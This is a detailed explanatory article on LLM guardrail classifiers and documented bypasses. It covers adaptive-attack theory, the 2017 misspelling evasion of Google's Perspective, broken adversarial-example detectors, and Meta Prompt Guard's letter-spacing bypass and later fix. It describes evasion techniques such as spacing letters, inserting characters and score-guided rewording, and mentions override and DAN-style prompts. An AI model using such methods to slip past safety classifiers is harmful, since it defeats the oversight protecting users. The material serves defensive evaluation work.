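# Guardrail classifiers bypassed soon after public release

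## What guardrail classifiers do and what an adaptive attacker changes

A guardrail classifier is a separate model or filter that labels the inputs or outputs of a large language model as allowed or blocked. Developers add them to chatbots and AI agents because language models do not reliably refuse harmful requests, even after being trained to do so. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to produce content its developer meant to block. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of forbidden requests, such as most questions about making chemical weapons. Models that process web pages, emails or files are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the text make the model act against the intent of its user or developer.

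Outsiders have bypassed several of these classifiers within days of getting access, including some that had done well in their developers' own tests. Much of the gap between those results and the later failures comes from what the tests measured, since a classifier can stop nearly every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against one person who studies it and keeps changing the attack.

### Position, score and threshold

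The simplest design is an input classifier, which checks the user's prompt, or a document the model is about to process, before the model produces anything. An output classifier checks the model's answer. If either one flags a text, the user gets a stock refusal. An input classifier has to predict from the prompt alone where the answer will go. An output classifier doesn't see the prompt, so an answer written in agreed code words may pass as harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a combined version built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This exchange classifier scores the answer together with the prompt that led to it, and repeats the check as the answer grows. The paper also describes a two-stage system in which a classifier that needs little computing time screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that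 needs more, so a false alarm at the first stage uses extra computing time but doesn't trigger a refusal.

Whatever its position, the classifier turns text into a number. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, a small classifier that screens for jailbreaks and prompt injection, first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), at most 512 at a time, according to its model card. The network then computes a raw value for each of three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. A softmax function exponentiates these values and divides each result by their total to give three probabilities. Developers use the jailbreak probability as the score for a user's messages, and the sum of the injection and jailbreak probabilities for third-party documents. In the card's example, a request for a poem scores about 0.00001, and a bare command to disregard earlier instructions scores about 0.9999.

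Output classifiers have to score an answer before it is complete, because chatbots display text as they generate it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* to estimate, after every token, the probability that the full answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold.

The system blocks a text x when its score s(x) is at least the threshold t, and lets it through otherwise. Lowering t catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. As long as some harmless texts score higher than some attacks, no value of t eliminates both missed attacks and false positives.

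Even a low false-positive rate blocks many harmless requests when traffic is heavy. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals on ordinary Claude traffic, which amounts to 3,800 more harmless requests blocked per million. An earlier prototype of the same system refused about 44% of traffic, or 440,000 requests per million, which is too many for a product. According to Prompt Guard's model card, its false-positive rate is 3.9% (39,000 per million) on a jailbreak dataset unrelated to its training data, and developers who find 3–5% too high should raise the threshold or retrain the model on their own data. The 2026 system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests per million.

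On most services, harmless requests also vastly outnumber attacks. If ten requests in a million are attacks, a classifier that catches all ten with a false-positive rate of 0.38% still raises about 380 false alarms for every attack. Developers therefore tend to set a limit on false positives first, then maximize detection within it. Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They set looser limits for two other sets of prompts.

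An attacker can exploit a detector's need to limit false positives. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that many of the injections that beat detectors in their tests showed no obvious harmful intent, and that the detectors could not have flagged them without blocking considerably more harmless text.

### Refusals trained into the model

A block by the classifier and a refusal by the model look much alike to the user, but the refusal comes from safety training, which changes the language model's parameters. A developer can add, retune or remove a classifier without changing the model.

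Sharma and colleagues estimated how much each part contributed, using a sample of prompts from red teamers, people authorized to attack the system to find its weaknesses. The attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew a sufficiently detailed harmful answer, was about 16% for a model without safety training and about 14% for one trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low, probably because the red teamers had often changed the meaning of the forbidden question to get it past the safeguards, so even an unprotected model gave few answers that counted as harmful.

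Added layers of defense vary widely in how much they help. In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection against models that operate a web browser, older safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

Published results often give only the total refusals for model and guardrail together. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by counting how often the guardrail's fixed refusal sentence appeared. The model never runs when the guardrail blocks a request, so any other refusal must be the model's own. They tested one text-only guardrail in front of two models, with 100 prompts in each condition. When the guardrail received disguised attacks as an attacker would send them, it accounted for 41–45% of the refusals. When the harmful request was in an image, which a text classifier never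 receives, it accounted for none. Its share rose to 99% when they gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guardrail would have.

The count shows whether the model or the guardrail refused, but it doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It does help in interpreting a reported bypass, which is an input or output that a classifier should have blocked but let through. A system may refuse everything in a test even though its guardrail blocks nothing, and the model may still refuse a text that the guardrail lets through.

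### Average case and worst case

A static test measures a defence on a fixed set of attacks that someone collected beforehand. Let D be a probability distribution over attacks. The static miss rate is

miss(D) = P[ s(x) < t ], with x drawn from D.

A tester who sees 2 misses among 200 attacks estimates a miss rate of 1%. This average predicts how well the classifier will perform against people who keep sending attacks like those in D.

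An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. Such an attacker starts with a harmful request q and may choose freely from R(q), the set of all rewordings that keep its meaning: paraphrases, translations, ciphers, stories. One rewording below the threshold is enough, so the classifier fails on q if

min s(x) < t, with the minimum taken over all x in R(q).

The worst-case miss rate is the share of harmful requests for which this inequality holds. It can be much higher than the static miss rate. If a classifier misses one in a hundred rewordings of every request, and the test samples rewordings uniformly, its static miss rate is 1% and its worst-case miss rate is 100%.

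In practice, a rewording also has to leave the model able to give a useful answer, which leaves fewer rewordings in R(q). Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

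Nobody can compute the minimum over R(q), because the set is practically endless. A tester can only search it, and the search gives a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate. Nasr and colleagues tell evaluators that they can try very hard to break a defence and fail, but cannot prove by testing that it is robust. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following a principle of cryptography that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

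*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that prompt injection defences with low attack success rates against a benchmark's fixed templates had rates of up to 50% against attacks adapted to the defence. Part of that difference may come from selection, because the fixed-template rates were measured on 420 cases and the adaptive rates on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

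### Repeated attempts

If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, all n attempts fail with probability 0.99^n, so at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.99^n. This is about 10% for 10 attempts, 50% for 69 and 87% for 200. Against a classifier that blocks 99.9%, an attacker needs about 2,000 attempts for roughly the same 87% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker can use each response to decide what to change next. The chance of success per try therefore tends to rise as the attack goes on. In one of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran, a program received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every try and used them to rewrite the prompt.

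Repeated attempts help an attacker less when they share a weakness. Two hundred variations on one idea may all fail if the classifier detects that idea. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains a related pattern in repeated attempts at many different tasks, including harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, as in the formula above. The average failure rate across many prompts falls more slowly because some prompts have a success rate close to zero. In the earlier example, if half of all forbidden requests got through 2% of the time and the other half never did, the average would still be 1% per try, but 200 tries would succeed for only 49% of the requests.

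Measurements of prompt injection against whole systems fit this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives newer figures for Claude Opus 5. The last column applies the independence formula to the single-attempt rate.

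| Model and source | Success in 1 attempt | Success within more attempts | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | practically 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | about 3% |

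The observed rates are lower than independent attempts would produce, but they keep rising with more attempts. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.6 was still 57.1% at 200 attempts.

Developers can also limit the number of attempts. If a company closed an account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker in the 99% example would have an 18% chance of success per account, and would then need a new account. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions that developers could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers when an investigation finds a weakness.

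Independence also matters in defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not expose the system. Two classifiers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their errors were unrelated, but classifiers with similar training tend to miss similar attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore analyses a stack of safeguards by what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers agreed with each other more than either did with a probe, a very small classifier that works on the language model's internal activations. Pairing a classifier with the probe gave better protection than pairing two classifiers.

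### What release gives an attacker

Before release, a developer's red team has a limited number of people and a deadline. After release, anyone can try to bypass the classifier for as long as it stays in use, and successful attackers can share what they find. When Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for one week in February 2025, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats.

How much an attacker learns from each attempt depends on the kind of access. With black-box access, an attacker can send inputs and see responses but cannot see the model's parameters. Some interfaces return a score with each response, so the attacker can see whether a change helped even when the request stays blocked. Others return only the final text, and an outsider may then be unable to tell whether the guardrail or the model refused. Public challenges can provide more feedback than ordinary products.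 Anthropic's challenge supplied an automated grader, whereas someone who wanted to use the forbidden instructions would have had to test them by following them.

With open weights, anyone can download the classifier, inspect its parameters and run it on a private computer, where no company counts the attempts or closes the account. An attacker can also calculate which changes to a text would lower the text's score. A bypass that works on the private copy also works against any product that relies on the same unmodified classifier at the same threshold. Meta acknowledges in the Prompt Guard card that open release lets attackers construct attacks aimed at the model. It still considers the classifier worth deploying, arguing that less motivated attackers use common, easily detected techniques and that an attack also has to get past the underlying language model.

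The history below covers defences that developers added to a model, that outsiders could use, test or download, and that someone demonstrably bypassed. It excludes jailbreaks of models that had only their trained refusals. A bypass counts even if the model behind the classifier then refused, because the classifier had already failed at its task.

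## 2017 to 2020: early filters and detectors fail against attackers who know them

Filters of this kind are older than chatbots. Google and Jigsaw, another Alphabet company, built Perspective, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. Its developers define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective did not guard a language model, but like a guardrail classifier it gave each text a score, which a website could use to hold comments back. It opened to the public on 23 February 2017. Four days later, engineers at the University of Washington posted a paper showing how to get insults past it.

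### Perspective and the misspelled insult

According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, Perspective learned from hundreds of thousands of comments that human reviewers labelled. It scores a new comment by its similarity to those the reviewers called toxic. The New York Times, whose moderators reviewed about 11,000 comments a day, was already testing a version. The developers put up a demonstration website where anyone could type a phrase and see its score.

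Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues used only that website for the attack in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took nine of the site's own sample phrases and altered the insulting words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or putting a full stop or spaces inside the word. The original phrases had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%. The altered versions scored between 2% and 20%, though any reader would still recognize the insults. Swapping two letters of "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%. Adding a second "i" to "idiot" lowered a comment about climate change from 84% to 20%, and putting a full stop inside "stupid" lowered another comment from 86% to 2%.

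The team ran these tests on 24 February, one day after the launch. Roberts (2017) reported the launch on 23 February in the Fortune article *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*. The University of Washington gives the same date for the demonstration site and says the paper was posted on 27 February.

Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34% and handled random changes to toxic words fairly well, so not every typo worked, and an attacker had to try several changes and check the score. But a change that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so the attacker could build a reusable dictionary of altered words.

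Hosseini and colleagues also added "not" to the same nine phrases, which made them harmless or nearly harmless. The scores hardly changed. "It's not stupid and wrong" still got 83%, and the nine ranged from 65% to 84%. No threshold could have sorted these examples correctly, because one low enough to catch all the altered insults would have flagged all the negated phrases too. Nine hand-picked phrases don't give an attack success rate, but they do show that a bypass took little effort, since the team didn't try to find the best change for each word.

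CJ Adams, product manager for Google's Perspective, praised the research in a statement printed in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017). He called the system very early-stage technology and agreed that it detects only patterns similar to the toxic examples it has already seen. He said that users and researchers could submit corrections, which would be used to improve the model. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, told the BBC that he expected Jigsaw to add such altered texts to its training data.

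Hosseini and colleagues had considered that fix but thought it impractical to train on every variant of every word. They wrote that a spelling checker in front of the model would catch many of the changes but might raise more false alarms. They also suggested temporarily blocking users the filter repeatedly flags.

In September 2018, The Next Web reported that typos, altered spacing and added harmless words could still fool Perspective. Technology Networks' *Hate Speech Detecting-AIs Tricked by Typos* reports that all seven hate-speech detectors tested at Aalto University failed, and that removing the spaces between words was the most effective single change. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) credits Perspective with large improvements over its first three years. But *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) found serious shortcomings in its detection of several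 categories of toxic language, even after a further update in 2022.

### Ten detectors of altered images

Researchers working on image classifiers found the same problem and measured it more thoroughly. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker adjusts the pixel values slightly in the direction that increases the error, then repeats the process with a new gradient, sometimes hundreds of times.

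Most attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had failed by 2017, so several teams built detectors that would reject the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, on small pictures of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and of everyday objects (CIFAR-10). Their basic attack looks for an altered image x′ that solves

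minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where x is the original image, the first term measures how far the two differ, and ℓ is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves toward the label the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between the two. To beat a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner changed the penalty so that it also rose whenever the detector was likely to object.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Against attackers unaware of any detector, six of the ten were already much less effective than their developers believed. Attackers with full knowledge got past all ten. Against these attackers, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the ten caught 98.5% of the altered digits when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the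 protected model, they succeeded every time, with images only about 10% further from the originals. Keeping this detector secret barely helped, since an attacker who trained a substitute on different data and attacked that succeeded 98% of the time against the real one.

The developers had missed these failures mainly because they tested with weak attacks. One detector recognized 99% of images made by two simple methods, but against a stronger standard attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. Another detector relied on the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always exactly zero but become slightly positive under typical attacks. It found nothing on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

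A tester could easily have stopped too soon with the detector that held up best. It ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. They found that their penalty function suited the method badly and wrote a new one, which raised the attack's success rate to 98%. The new attack had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as before, although people still could not see the difference. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

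### Attacks that stall and look like robustness

A defence may withstand an attack only because the attack is weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one whose developers claimed protection only against black-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients: the defence made the gradient useless to attacks that followed it, but adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

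One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to alter the image. The developers' own attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. A second version, which the developers had also trained on adversarial examples, fell from 80% to 30%, which was lower than the accuracy of a classifier trained the same way without the encoding.

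In the developers' tests, images made to fool a different model reduced the second version's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the second version reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so the full-access attack must have stalled, which was a sign that the 80% figure was too high.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. The strongest attack its developers tested left 32.8% accuracy. They had considered an attack covering many more of the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of those choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

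The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were as robust as their developers claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Even the stronger one labelled only 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Thirteen defences, most with adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, meaning a test against an attacker who knew about the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose a varied set of thirteen defences from leading conferences before knowing which would fail, and bypassed them all. Three of the original papers had no explicit adaptive test. Most of the others had one that didn't fit the defence, often because the developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. The table gives six examples on CIFAR-10, where accuracy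 is the share of attacked images that the system still handles correctly.

| Defence | Developers' figure | After Tramèr and colleagues' attack | What the developers' test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | It followed gradients that the defence had scrambled, instead of averaging them over a wider area |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Its images drew unusually high confidence from the classifier, which gave them away |
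| Error Correcting Codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic in the code hid the gradient |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% accuracy | 0% | It stopped after 10 steps in some attacks, long before they had converged |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% | It averaged finished attacks, instead of averaging the gradient at each step |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 30% accuracy | 11% | It tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes when one would have been enough |

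The Mixup Inference model scored 42.5% without the defence, so the defence had added almost nothing. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training is more worrying for evaluators. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right and at first expected it to withstand their attacks, but one line of the attack's objective was flawed.

Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were generally simpler than the ones the developers had used, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each attack needs tuning to its defence. They did not call the underlying ideas worthless, and some of the defences kept part of their accuracy under attack.

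### The rule for testing a defence

These papers established the rule that a defence should be tested with an attack designed against it, which evaluators of language-model guardrails later adopted. Athalye and colleagues add that the tester should build the attack only after the defence is completely specified, and that only the stated threat model (what the attacker knows and may do) should limit the attack. If the developers then change the defence, the old result no longer applies and the tester has to attack the new version.

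The rule also affects how to add up results. Suppose f(a(x)) is 1 when the defence withstands attack a on input x, and 0 when it fails. A common way to report robustness is to average over all inputs for each attack and give the lowest average. Athalye and colleagues recommend finding the best attack for each input first:

robustness = mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ].

If one attack beats the defence on half the inputs and another beats it on the other half, the defence holds 50% of the time on average, but 0% of the time against an attacker who can try both. For detectors, Carlini and Wagner also ask for the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

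A test that gives the attacker full knowledge of a defence can understate its protection against outsiders, who seldom know everything about it. The developers of one set of image transformations told Athalye and colleagues that theirs might be stronger against someone who lacked the exact details. But secrecy had added little protection in the substitute-model test, and the Washington team had needed only Perspective's scores to evade it. Athalye and colleagues conclude that a believable threat model should at least let the attacker know the design and training method and send queries.

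### From pixels to words

The rule also applies to text because the attacker's task has the same form. An altered image must fool both the classifier and the detector, just as a disguised prompt must get past the guardrail and still draw a useful answer from the model.

Searching for an attack on text differs from searching for one on images. An attacker can shift every pixel by 3% of its range and leave a picture that looks unchanged, but letters can't be changed by a small percentage. The number of changed letters is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since adding "not" reverses a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Image researchers can therefore guarantee a certain accuracy within a fixed distance of the original, but text researchers have no equally natural limit to set. An attacker on text has many more changes to choose from,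 but the gradient is less directly useful because one word can't be gradually turned into another. The failure of thermometer encoding suggests that this difficulty is not enough to serve as a defence.

Text that evades a filter must also make sense to its recipient. The altered insults worked against Perspective because people can read past typos. Text that gets past a guardrail goes to a language model instead. Letter spacing, one of the tricks from 2017, became important again in 2024 as an attack on Meta's Prompt Guard, partly because language models can often read spaced-out text.

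Of the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues tested, the only one that did not deal with images comes closest to this situation. It checked a speech-recognition system by comparing its transcript of the opening part of a recording with the matching part of its transcript of the whole recording. Causing just any error usually produces only misspellings, so the attackers had to make the system transcribe a phrase they had chosen. They succeeded every time, and the defence raised the typical change to the sound only from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536. They could also check each success automatically by comparing the transcript with the chosen phrase. With a chatbot, someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful and useful, so the measured success rate also depends on the grader.

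## July 2024 to April 2025: Meta's Prompt Guard and the spacing bypass

Meta released Prompt-Guard-86M on 23 July 2024 with its Llama 3.1 language models. Six days later Robust Intelligence, which sold AI security products, published a simple way to bypass it. When the company's researchers put spaces between the letters of malicious prompts, the share that the classifier detected fell from 100% to 0.2%.

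### What Meta released

Meta built the classifier on mDeBERTa, a small multilingual model from Microsoft that analyses text but doesn't write answers. Meta fine-tuned the model, training it further on a narrower task, with texts that included harmless web pages and user prompts, known attacks, Meta's own synthetic attacks, and prompts from red teaming of earlier versions. The classifier has 86 million parameters in its main network and another 192 million in its word embeddings. It can run without specialized hardware, so a developer can check every message before passing it to a much larger language model.

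The jailbreak label covers explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. The injection label is much broader and covers any command that seems out of place, such as a line on a web page asking the model to recommend a certain product. Users are supposed to give commands, so Meta recommended the injection label only for third-party text. Meta reported these results in the model card:

| Test set | Attacks detected | False positives |
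|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same datasets as the training texts | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections from the same datasets as the training texts | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks from an unrelated English dataset | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| The unrelated jailbreaks in eight languages | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Difficult injections hidden in documents | 71.4% | 1.0% |

These were all static tests. Meta warned that the numbers would not match real traffic exactly and that new kinds of attack would appear. It described the classifier as a starting point, and advised developers to fine-tune it on data from their own application and combine it with other protections. The fine-tuning advice was mainly meant to address the fact that a prompt can be an attack in one application and an ordinary request in another. Fine-tuning would probably not have helped against the spacing bypass unless a developer's data included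 spaced-out attacks.

According to the card, it tends to be easier for a classifier to spot elaborate jailbreaks that defeat a language model's safety training, such as the "DAN" prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. That holds only if attackers can't hide the text from the classifier while keeping it readable for the language model.

### How a word becomes tokens

Both models take tokens as input, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer builds other words from pieces. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) lists the tokens that the second version of Prompt Guard produces for a sample text, in which "completely" becomes "complete" and "ly". If someone types the same word with a space after each letter, a tokenizer that treats spaces as boundaries produces ten single-letter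 tokens instead.

The network then looks up each token's embedding, a row of numbers adjusted during training to reflect how the token is used. Unlike the embedding of "complete", the embedding of "c" contains very little information about meaning. A network can still work out the word from its letters, much as it works out a sentence from its words, but it has to learn to do this.

Large language models have usually learned to read spaced-out words. They have far more parameters than Prompt Guard and train on far more text, some of it oddly spaced. SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* reports that ChatGPT and Claude both understood a spaced-out request to reveal their system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Chester, an engineer at the security firm SpecterOps, thought a classifier of Prompt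 Guard's size was unlikely to make sense of broken-up words that OpenAI's much larger o3 could easily reconstruct.

A small classifier in front of a large model is vulnerable to any way of writing, not just unusual spacing, that the large model can read and the classifier can't. This mismatch is common because developers choose small classifiers for being fast and cheap to run.

### Comparing two sets of embeddings

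Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at Robust Intelligence, and his colleagues found the weakness by studying what fine-tuning had changed. Microsoft's base model and Meta's classifier were both public, so they could compare the embedding of each token before and after. Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) gives the mean absolute error for the tokens that the two models share. If a token's embedding has d numbers, b₁ to b_d in the base model and f₁ to f_d in the classifier, this is

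MAE = (1/d) · Σ |f_j − b_j|, summed over j from 1 to d.

The average change over all shared tokens was less than 0.0003. The tokens that changed most included "poem", "passage" and "news". "Poem" is used in a known attack that asks a chatbot to repeat the word forever, which can make it output parts of its training data. Security-related terms had also changed noticeably. Single English letters, emojis and special characters had hardly changed.

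The likely explanation is that training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when the token appears in the training texts. If nearly all of Meta's example attacks consisted of ordinary words, training would have changed the letters' embeddings very little.

The comparison suggested a weakness but did not prove it, because fine-tuning also changes the layers that combine the embeddings. Those layers could have learned to recognize spelled-out words even if the embeddings of individual letters stayed the same. Robust Intelligence therefore had to test the classifier on actual prompts.

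### The test on 450 prompts

The researchers tested Prompt Guard on 450 malicious prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse. It flagged all 450 in their original form, but only one after the researchers spaced out the letters and removed the punctuation. They made the same mechanical change to every prompt, without tuning it to any of them. The result puts the detection rate for similar prompts altered this way below about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

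According to SC Media, the set comprised 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks, and the one prompt that the classifier still caught after spacing was an injection. The split probably reflects Prompt Guard's own labels, since it also labelled a plain question about making a bomb as an injection. If so, the 100% starting figure makes the classifier look better than it was, because a service that followed Meta's advice and checked its users' messages only for jailbreaks would have blocked 17 of the 450 prompts, or 3.8%, before anyone added a space. All 450 prompts were also malicious, so the test did not measure how many harmless requests the classifier would have flagged. The effect of spacing is still clear, because the researchers applied the same rule to the same prompts with and without the added spaces.

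The test measured only the classifier, so the 99.8% success rate is the share of prompts that got past the filter. The share that would have drawn a harmful answer is unknown. ChatGPT and Claude both refused the spaced-out request for their system prompts, but this is weak evidence about other models because both have extensive safety training. Chester expected developers to put Prompt Guard in front of smaller models that they run themselves. Those models might obey a spaced-out attack more readily, or they might not understand it.

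The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* lists the case as a hazard, with no actual harm reported. The entry is part of a database that uses AI to classify news about AI incidents.

Robust Intelligence had a commercial reason to publicize the failure of a free competitor. It later became part of Cisco, which republished the analysis and invited readers to learn about its own AI security product. But anyone could check the claim by downloading the classifier and trying it, and Meta acknowledged the problem.

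### The repair

Robust Intelligence contacted Meta, suggested countermeasures and reported the problem on GitHub, where Meta publishes the code for its Llama models. According to SC Media, the GitHub report went up the week before Robust Intelligence's post of 29 July, and so within five days of the release. Robust Intelligence wrote in the post that Meta was working on a fix. In a later version, Cisco wrote that Meta had fixed the problem.

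One quick repair is to clean up the text before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier itself. DragonHPC's software library documentation, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, describes a "hotfix" for removing spaces that break up larger tokens. The researchers who defeated Perspective with misspelled insults in 2017 had proposed a similar repair, running a spelling checker before the filter. This kind of repair protects only developers whose software includes the extra step.

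Meta added a fix for the spacing bypass in Prompt Guard 2, which it presented on 29 April 2025, nine months after the disclosure. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe the classifier in *LlamaFirewall* as part of a set of guardrails for AI agents that Meta uses in its own operations. They write that the classifier's tokenizer resists tricks such as inserted spaces and fragmented words.

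Chester opened the new tokenizer's configuration file and found that it deletes every space before it splits the text. The sentence "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest". If n(x) is the text x without its spaces, then

n(x) = n(x′) implies s(x) = s(x′),

where s is the classifier's score. A spaced-out prompt and its ordinary version turn into the same string, so they get the same tokens and the same score. The classifier doesn't need to learn anything about spaced-out text for this to work, and nobody has to collect examples of it. The file also converts unusual Unicode characters to standard ones and then removes spaces again, which catches any that the conversion produced. The rule covers only spaces, however. An attacker who also deletes punctuation or changes letters still produces a different string.

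Without spaces, the tokenizer has to find the words again. Every token in its vocabulary has a logarithmic score based on how probable the token is. Of all the ways to split the string into tokens t₁ to t_k, the tokenizer picks the one that gives the highest value of

log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_k).

This usually recovers the original words, but in the sample Chester printed, "and refuse" became "andre" and "fuse", and "in any" became "ina" and "ny". The spaces had told the tokenizer where each word began, and the repair discarded that information to make the classifier immune to added spaces. Chester reported bypasses of the new version within five weeks of its release. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) evaded Prompt Guard and five other systems by inserting characters, among other methods.

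### What Meta's new figures measure

The model card for the second version, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, compares it with the original. A smaller variant has 22 million parameters and is built on a base model without multilingual training.

| Measure | Original | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate (English) | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
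| AUC (English) | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| AUC (several languages) | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Attacks prevented on AgentDojo at a 3% loss of utility | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Time per check of 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The original model had an AUC of 0.987 but detected only 21.2% of attacks when the threshold was set to block 1% of harmless texts. This can happen if a small share of harmless texts gets some of the highest scores, because the threshold must then be set above the scores of most attacks. (For the larger new model's English AUC, Chennabasappa and colleagues report 0.98, while the model card lists 0.998.)

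Meta credits the improvement from 21.2% to 97.5% to a new loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The usual part of the loss penalizes wrong labels. Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy,

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)),

where f_k(x) is the network's raw value for label k. Very large raw values make the energy strongly negative. Penalizing this on harmless training prompts discourages the classifier from becoming too certain about the particular harmless texts that it has seen. It then raises fewer false alarms on unfamiliar ones.

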